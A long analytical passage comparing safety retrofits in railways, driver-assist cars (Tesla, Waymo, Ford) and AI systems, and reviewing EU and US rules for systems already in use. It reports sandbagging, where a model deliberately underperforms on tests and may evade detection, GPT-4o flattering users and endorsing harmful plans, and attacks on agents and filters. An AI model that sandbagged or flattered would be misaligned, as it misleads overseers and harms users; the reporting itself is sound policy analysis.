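Amodei fears that companies will drop safety measures to save money. He describes filters against biological weapons as a possible prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each company gains by abandoning a precaution even though all of them would be better off if everyone kept it. The company that removes its filter saves the whole cost, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. In January 2026 he wrote that some companies had no such filters and that nothing obliged the others to keep theirs. He therefore expects that governments may have to act. (Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, since its competitors would then have to bear a cost that it already pays.)

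Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of industrial disasters. They argue that organisations tend to see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects, and that it often takes a disaster before anyone enforces a precaution. Selection bias weakens their evidence, which comes mainly from cases where something went wrong, such as the Challenger space shuttle and the 737 MAX.

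The record on filters only partly supports this view. Anthropic introduced its classifiers without waiting for an attack, because its own tests suggested that its models were approaching a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also added filters to their hosted models. At an overhead of 1%, the invented provider would save 0.3% of its revenue by removing its filter, which seems too little to justify the risk of being blamed for an attack. At 23.7%, it would be seriously tempted to remove the filter, particularly if it were short of processors. The cheaper version also requires access to the model's internals and engineers who can build probes, so smaller companies may pay closer to the old price.

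AI filters are easier for their owners to remove than train protection. A railroad that took out PTC would save on maintenance but would not recover the cost of installation. A provider that turns off a filter immediately saves the full cost of running it, and users may not notice. For hosted models, the greater danger may therefore be that companies install a safety measure promptly and later weaken it.

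### Whether central updates will prevent delay

The opposite view is that AI companies have little reason to delay a correction they can make centrally, and that they will soon replace a faulty model anyway. OpenAI does not make this argument in full, but its description of its Safety Reasoner tool provides much of the support for it. Because the tool follows a written policy, staff can change what it blocks faster than they could retrain an ordinary filter. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict rules and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks, whereas railways cannot try out train protection in this way.

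AI models are also replaced much sooner than railway signals, which last for decades. Amodei lists four models that Anthropic released with stronger safeguards between May 2025 and January 2026. Replacing a model can reduce a risk without any retrofit. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite OpenAI figures from a test of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Attackers given fifteen attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor.

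These are good reasons to expect quick changes to hosted models. They do not apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and they apply only partly to a car whose owner will keep it for fifteen years. The provider of a new model also has to train new probes for it, and the new model's behaviour may be harder to check. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, described GPT-6 Astra as very hard to monitor or control.

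Quick delivery also shortens only the last stage of a correction. Somebody must first recognise the danger, decide that it is serious and choose a remedy. A provider that can correct a fault in an afternoon could still mistake a danger for an inconvenience, as General Motors did with its ignition switch.

### Whether the comparison with rail misleads

Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations developing AI have the same problems with incentives, rushed work and unwelcome news as organisations in older industries. They therefore reject the assumption that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety, an assumption they attribute to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, three prominent writers on catastrophic risks from AI. They are also sceptical of filters as a main defence, since a system can cause harm even when every component works as designed.

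A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. For some risks, no working safeguard exists yet, so a company cannot be late in installing one. One such risk is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could, which might make it appear safer or less capable than it is. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI regards training the model to have the right aims as its main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer.

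Even the devices that do exist are less dependable than train protection, because attackers study AI filters and adapt to them, a problem train protection does not face. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attackers bypassed twelve recently published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original reports for most of those defences gave attack success rates close to zero. A provider may therefore have a better reason to wait for stronger evidence before installing such a defence than a railway had to delay installing a tested train stop.

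The comparison with rail still holds for part of the problem, because railways also spent years without a finished device. Development was slow partly because suppliers had few customers. Tools for detecting sandbagging could also be slow to develop if no company expects to have to use them.

Railways also had ways to reduce the danger in the meantime, such as lower speed limits and a second crew member. A provider that cannot tell whether a model is sandbagging can still restrict the model's tools, require a person to approve its actions, or limit who may use it. These measures need no new invention and little extra computing, but they remove some of the speed and independence that customers pay for, which could cost a provider more than any of the filters.

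## How quickly deployed AI systems have been corrected

Tesla can update the software in two million cars remotely, but it took more than six years to file a recall after the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked it to change its Autopilot system. OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty version of ChatGPT three days after releasing it. Both companies could update their products centrally, so the difference in speed must have another cause.

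### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 while using Autopilot, when his Tesla hit a truck. After investigating, the NTSB recommended in September 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the kinds of road they were designed for. It also called for a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing whether they moved the steering wheel.

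Fortune (2017) reported that Tesla promised to evaluate the NTSB's recommendations and keep telling customers to stay attentive. Four years later, Tesla had sent the NTSB no official response, while the other five companies had told the agency what they would do, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. PBS noted that the NTSB had by then investigated three fatal Tesla crashes.

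The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was the regulator that could order a change. In its 2020 report on a later fatal crash, the NTSB called federal oversight insufficient. It asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and drivers' foreseeable misuse of it made the system unreasonably dangerous, and NHTSA (2020) responded that June. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, Teslarati reports. It took its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later, on 12 December. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

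Tesla defended doing so little before then by saying that Autopilot only assists drivers, who remain responsible for paying attention. It did not give cost as the reason. Tesla paid for the update, and drivers put up with more warnings.

Once Tesla had agreed to act, it updated most of the recalled cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the total as 2,031,220 cars, of which 90% had the update by Tesla's first progress report in May 2024. The last cars took longer, even though the update didn't require a garage visit. In January 2026 about 24,000 cars still lacked the update, and Tesla had reached fewer than 2,000 in the previous three months.

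The recall had five parts. Tesla made the warnings larger on two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and demanded more attention from them near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. It suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added a setting that makes a nudge of the wheel cancel both the automatic steering and the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. Without this setting, a nudge can cancel the steering but leave the cruise control on, and the driver may not realise that nobody is steering.

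Since 2017 the NTSB had wanted Tesla to confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, but none of these changes did so. NHTSA also doubted that the changes were adequate, and in April 2024 it opened a formal query into the recall. Within weeks it had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, the driver lost control on a slippery road, and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering. The new setting was meant to solve this last problem, but in cars that Tesla had updated remotely it was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and a driver could change it while moving.

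Twenty crashes are not enough to show that the recall failed, because calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, and NHTSA was still asking Tesla for that figure. NHTSA's track tests are better evidence on a narrower point. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The optional setting is a weakness whatever the crash rate, because it cannot help when it is switched off, as with the automatic train protection on the train that crashed at Southall.

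Since 23 January 2026, Tesla has not supplied Autopilot as a standard feature on new cars in North America, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). Existing owners keep it, according to Auto Connected Car News' *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026). The immediate pressure came from a dispute about advertising, in which California's motor vehicle department had found the name misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

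Old hardware may limit later corrections. In March 2026, in a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, NHTSA (2026) planned to find out which cars were compatible with an updated system that detects when camera visibility is poor. As in an ordinary retrofit, incompatible cars would need new parts or have to go without the update.

### Waymo and the school buses

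Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owned every car affected by its recall in 2025, so it did not have to wait for customers to install anything. Its cars had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

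NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own chronology. The first known case happened on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send it out without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The last car was corrected eight weeks after the first known case, and nobody had been hurt. The formal recall followed in December.

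Waymo's date for the start of the problem is questionable. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six incidents since May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so at least one must have had another cause. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency already thought earlier incidents were likely when a news report prompted it to open its first investigation on 17 October.

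Incidents also continued after the correction. Schools in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo had reported updating its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the schools had documented 23 in total by late January. The NTSB also investigated another incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

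In one of these cases, a person was at fault as well as the car's software. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this sequence as a preliminary finding. To prevent the mistake, Waymo would have had to change how it trains its assistants, or no longer let one answer set a stopped car moving again. Correcting how the car predicts traffic would not have prevented it.

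Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and its safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall. Austin once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, according to a Waymo statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many buses each group met, and even a favourable comparison would not show that the correction had worked.

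In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

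Austin's school district had proposed a simpler precaution, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. An email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), shows that NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request. The district's police chief said that the company disagreed with the schools about the risk (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

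Waymo did not mention money, but stopping would have cost it fares at busy times of day. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the fines were $300 each. Fines for all 23 incidents would therefore have totaled $6,900, an amount a company could ignore.

Waymo has accepted such restrictions at other times. When its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026, a safety committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and deal with the causes. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). In April it had also changed how its cars operated as an interim remedy for a danger on flooded roads, according to another filing with NHTSA (2026). The company was therefore willing to give up some business when its own staff thought a danger serious enough, but it was less willing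 when the warning came from a school district.

### Ford BlueCruise

Carmakers were still struggling to check that drivers were paying attention seven years after the NTSB's first recommendations. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera watches their eyes. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour, in San Antonio in February 2024 and in Philadelphia that March, killing three people in total.

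The San Antonio driver kept looking away from the road, and each brief glance back reset the warning timer, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In Philadelphia, the system rated the driver, who had been drinking, as attentive for the last five seconds before impact. A picture from the system's camera shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the NTSB thinks she was probably using a phone.

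Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company (NTSB, 2026). Its data systems did not directly report airbag deployments, and the ability to update cars remotely is of little use when the manufacturer does not know about crashes.

In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford improve its driver monitoring and stop drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off. Both recommendations apply only to new vehicles, although the NTSB had spent fifty years asking railroads to equip existing trains. One possible reason is that existing cars have limited sensors. CBT News reports that the NTSB concluded both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

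### ChatGPT's flattery and its younger users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or beliefs. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

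OpenAI explained in May that, before the release, some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that its standard tests looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. The correction was easy because the old model was still available and nobody depended on the new one. Restoring the old model removed what the update had added, but not any tendency to flatter that the old model already had.

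Protection for teenagers took longer. A public warning came in October 2024, when a mother sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Five weeks later OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT, almost three years after its launch. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be under 18.

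OpenAI attributed the difficulty to a conflict between protecting teenagers and respecting adults' privacy and freedom. The conflict is real, because any system that guesses ages will restrict some adults until they prove their age. But it does not explain the delay in introducing parental controls, which affect only families that choose to link their accounts. Because linking is optional, the controls do not protect teenagers whose parents never set them up.

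Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints include claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted, or failed to discourage, suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Courts have not yet tested the allegations. To judge the corrections, they would have to separate harm before September 2025 from harm since.

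### A protocol with thousands of owners

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. A company that wants agents to use its database, for example, runs a small program called a server that lists the available tools and carries out an agent's requests. The first version of the standard did not specify how a server should check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 added a method but left it optional.

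By then many people had built servers, and no one could update them all. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers that anyone on the internet could reach. They checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without requiring a password or other proof of identity. If those 119 were a random sample, at least 97% of the servers were almost certainly unprotected. Some may have been harmless experiments, and the search could not find servers inside private networks, so the figure does not describe all users of the protocol.

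Anthropic could publish a correction to the standard in a day, but each server owner had to install it, test it and pay for the work. An owner who did nothing might never notice a problem, and the data at risk could belong to customers. Railroads faced the same split incentive with positive train control (PTC), although a server owner who installs a correction is safer even if no one else does. Open-weight models are even harder to correct because their users may not want the safer version.

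### Anthropic's delay of a new model

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

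These steps could be expensive for a company whose competitors are still releasing models. They are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a cost for safety without an accident or an order. But their effect on risk may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

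The announcement is weaker evidence about retrofits, because neither the delay nor the pause changes a model that customers already use. A company that delays a new product gives up income it does not yet have, and nobody has built a business on that product. Tesla made the same distinction between new and old with Autopilot in 2026, as British ministers had with automatic train protection in 1995.

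### What the quick corrections have in common

| Case | First documented warning | Correction | Reason offered for delay | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | September 2017, NTSB recommendations | December 2023 recall | Drivers are responsible for paying attention | Tesla | Regulator questioned it within five months |
| Waymo and school buses | May 2025 in Atlanta; September by Waymo's account | 5–17 November 2025 | None for the software; disputed the risk when asked to pause | Waymo | Incidents continued; new query in November 2026 |
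| Ford BlueCruise | February 2024 crash | Recommended for new cars in March 2026 | Ford learned of one crash a month late | Ford, if it complies | Not yet known |
| GPT-4o flattery | Testers' doubts before release in April 2025 | Withdrawal from 28 April 2025 | Other tests and user trials looked good | OpenAI | Removed the faulty update |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | October 2024 lawsuit against another company | September 2025 and January 2026 | Conflict with privacy and freedom | OpenAI; adults who must prove their age | Disputed in court |
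| Model Context Protocol | Missing from the first version, November 2024 | Optional standard in March 2025 | No central owner | Each server's owner | All 119 servers checked in July 2025 were open |

Central control made quick correction possible but did not guarantee it. With Autopilot, 75 months passed between the NTSB's recommendations and the recall, while the software update reached 90% of the cars in less than five months.

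The two fastest corrections, at OpenAI and Waymo, dealt with faults that a recent update had introduced or made worse. Engineers could compare the new version with the old one, and nobody at either company had spent years defending the faulty behaviour. Autopilot's weakness, by contrast, was part of its original design, and to correct it Tesla had to accept that customers' inattention was partly the company's own problem.

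Companies also moved faster when a correction took little away from customers. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model without withdrawing ChatGPT. Waymo did not agree to keep its cars off the road at school hours, and Tesla did not agree to confine Autopilot to highways. Either restriction would have removed part of what customers were paying for. The loss of a feature that customers like may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a safeguard's computing cost, which engineers can reduce.

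Companies often acted shortly after outside pressure. Tesla filed its recall eight weeks after NHTSA raised its concerns with the company, and OpenAI introduced parental controls five weeks after the parents' lawsuit. Waymo's committee approved its correction 13 days after NHTSA opened an investigation, but the company's engineers were already working on the problem that month and might have finished just as soon without the regulator.

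Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, which tend to occur together. The GPT-4o update, for example, had a single owner, a recent cause, a working predecessor and a cheap remedy. Separating the effects would require cases where only one of those was missing. The dates are also uncertain. If Waymo's first warning came in May rather than September, the delay before correction was about six months rather than eight weeks.

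The cases are also public for different reasons. American carmakers have to report recalls, so their slow corrections leave a dated record. The GPT-4o problem became public because millions of people were using the model. A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model may tell nobody, whether it corrects the fault the same afternoon or decides to leave it.

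## What the law requires of AI systems already in use

In 1995 British ministers accepted automatic train protection for new high-speed lines but rejected it for existing track. The European Union's AI Act similarly largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant duties begin, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties by a year or more. The United States has no equivalent federal law. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report certain incidents, but neither state sets a safety standard that a model already in use must meet.

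### Old systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks and show that it conforms to the Act.

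Under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect has to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, apply to older systems regardless. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must also comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The law may therefore require a welfare office to retrofit its software while a bank with similar software has no such duty.

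The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, explains in its preamble which systems count as old. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the AI Act's duties take effect, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027, a month before the duties begin, could still be selling it in 2035 without meeting them, while a rival that enters the market in January 2028 would have to comply from its first sale.

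The Act's nearest definition of a significant change is that of a "substantial modification" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An old system may never have had such an assessment, so it is hard to tell which changes its provider had planned.

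The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid large improvements, because a redesign that makes an old system much safer could make every duty apply at once, while a minor correction leaves the system exempt. How much this matters depends on how often a provider would redesign the system anyway. Companies change hosted software constantly, and a business that builds on another developer's model may have to rebuild its program when that model is retired. The exemption will probably last longest for software inside machines and for programs that nobody maintains, which are also among the hardest to correct.

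The rule is poorly suited to AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent run a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but with the same design and new customers at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because Article 111(2) depends on design alone, an old agent could become more dangerous in a new setting and remain exempt. Many agents would fall outside the high-risk duties anyway, because they do not belong to either group.

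### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 for old systems | Unchanged | Must comply |
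| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | Must comply |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for older systems | Must comply |

On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave missing standards as their main reason for the postponement. Both the technical standards that would show providers how to comply and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were late. They wrote that keeping the 2026 date despite these delays would risk a significant increase in the cost of compliance, but they put no figure on the increase. They also did not claim that the safeguards were worth less than they cost, which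 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had claimed about positive train control (PTC). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the vote, also presents the postponement as a way to make sure that standards and support are ready.

The decision therefore resembles the 2015 extension of the PTC deadline more than the 1995 rejection of automatic train protection. In both Brussels and Washington, legislators had set a date before anyone had finished the tools for meeting it. But the PTC extension only delayed protection, because railroads still had to equip every required line. The AI Act's exemption depends on the date the duties begin, so postponing that date by 16 months for Annex III systems also increased the number of exempt systems. A credit-scoring system first sold in March 2027 would have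 had to comply under the original timetable, but now it may never have to.

Once the EU publishes the standards, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The new dates do not depend on publication, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension. But the 2026 date was also fixed, and if the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies could repeat the argument that worked this time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU gave itself more time without reducing what the Act demands. Anyone who thinks the duties themselves are too expensive will have the same objection when those duties take effect.

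### Duties that do reach existing systems

The EU AI Act sets a retrofit deadline for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The same grace period covers a modified version if both it and the original were released before August 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*.

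Providers of most of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission does not expect them to retrain an old model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, where that is not feasible. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that they must instead disclose what information is missing and justify the gap. This limit is sensible, since a provider may no longer be able to reconstruct how it trained a model, but it makes the retrofit largely paperwork. Providers of the most powerful models must also identify and reduce systemic risks. By August 2027 many providers will have replaced their older hosted models, but downloaded copies of older open-weight models will still be in use.

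Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating models, seeking measures to reduce risk and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For the invented AI provider with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is ten times the yearly cost of a filter with a 1% overhead, but less than half the cost of one with a 23.7% overhead. The threat of a single fine would therefore give the provider a much stronger reason to keep the cheaper filter than the more expensive one.

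The content-marking rule required a change to working software. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark what those systems produce, so that other software can recognise it as AI-generated. This grace period was only four months, compared with the seven years Congress first gave railroads. Data Protection Report notes that most organisations need their model's developer to supply the marking. As in other cases, one company depends on another, but here one developer's change can serve many customers. It is too early to know how many providers met the deadline.

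Also on 2 December, the EU began to prohibit AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers providers that put a system designed for this purpose on the market, and providers whose system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards. Parliament and the Council suggested measures such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection, but did not prescribe a particular one. They also allowed for the difficulty of correcting open-source releases. "Reasonable" here is somewhat like "reasonably practicable" in British law, but without the test of gross disproportion.

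The same law postponed one set of safeguards and imposed another in less than five months. Cost cannot fully explain the difference, because filters and retraining cost money too. Lawmakers already knew of many victims of "nudification" apps and had a fairly clear idea of the remedy. The high-risk duties, by contrast, cover dozens of different uses and mostly concern harm that has not yet happened.

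### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down completely.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, reviews the objections. Critics said that compliance costs would burden start-ups most and leave the market to large companies that could afford them. They also feared that developers would stop sharing models openly if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The claim that compliance costs would hurt small companies directly is weak, because a company that can spend $100 million training one model is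 not small. A stronger argument is that many small companies build on open models and would be hurt if large developers stopped releasing them.

In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill covered too little, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it regulated. The bill covered only models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, so falling prices would have let increasingly powerful models escape it. One forecast put the price of a training run with 10²⁶ operations at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold. An early draft had also covered any model of similar ability, whatever its training required, but legislators removed that clause under pressure from technology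 companies and trade associations.

California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). As enacted, it also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

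These reporting duties apply to existing models as well as new ones. But a developer can comply with both laws by reporting an incident without changing the model, unless its own published framework commits it to do more, so the developer sets much of its own standard.

Federal policy leaves even more to developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for companies to share models with government evaluators. The order rules out using that system as a basis for compulsory licensing, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper. Trump had tried to override state AI laws with an order in December 2025, and in March the administration urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust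 regulations...*). The two state laws are therefore vulnerable, and there is no federal law yet to replace them.

### The argument for lighter rules

Train protection was a known remedy for a known danger. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that AI has no equivalent yet or, as he puts it, no three-point seat belt. Scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. A law requiring good scores on those tests might lock in a poor measure of safety.

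*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares rules and guidance in the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds that their computing thresholds count only the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it. A developer can therefore stay below a threshold while making a smaller model more capable by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times.

Koonin adds that a company could respond to intolerable supervision by moving abroad or publishing its model's weights. Rules in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and slowing AI down would also delay better medical diagnosis and new drugs. He warns that even a simple duty to keep records can turn into "compliance theater".

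Past retrofits partly support this argument. A rule on fuel-tank inerting in 2001 might have locked airlines into the heavier design, and a law passed in January 2025 could have forced every AI provider to use filters with an overhead of 23.7%. But in both cases the engineers who found a less burdensome method worked for an organisation that already wanted the protection, so freedom to choose a method is useful only if someone also has a reason to look for a better one.

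Arbel would use rewards to supply that reason. Governments could offer tax credits for safety research, favor safer systems when buying their own, award prizes, and refund customers part of the price of certified services. The refunds are the most relevant to systems already in use, because a provider could win customers by improving and certifying an existing service. But the refunds would need reliable certification, which is difficult for the same reason that mandates are.

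Arbel's examples also show the limits of relying on the market. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Volvo made three-point belts standard in 1959, but American law did not require belts in new cars until 1968. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave the team 1% to 2%.

The EU has found ways to help small firms without excusing everyone else. The Digital Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system and lowers the maximum fines for somewhat larger companies. But the postponement applies to companies of every size, so the burden on small firms cannot justify all of it.

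The case for lighter rules is strongest against laws that prescribe a particular safeguard, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents or to be able to withdraw a dangerous system. Neither duty depends on knowing the best way to make a model safe. Koonin himself wants developers in the United States to keep records of incidents and tests for a government body that could require them to reduce a risk.

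### Who investigates and who can order a correction

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report one, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of infrastructure. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay.

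For high-risk systems, these deadlines will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts old, unchanged systems from the whole Act apart from its prohibitions. On a plain reading, their providers do not have to report serious incidents under the Act even after that date. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may require a report. Still, the exemption could leave regulators with the least information about the systems that have had the least scrutiny, and make it hard to discover that an old system needs a retrofit.

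In the EU, regulators can order a correction. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. The Omnibus confirmed that the AI Office can withdraw or recall a system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. A recall of a hosted system can mean switching it off, but no order could switch off every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

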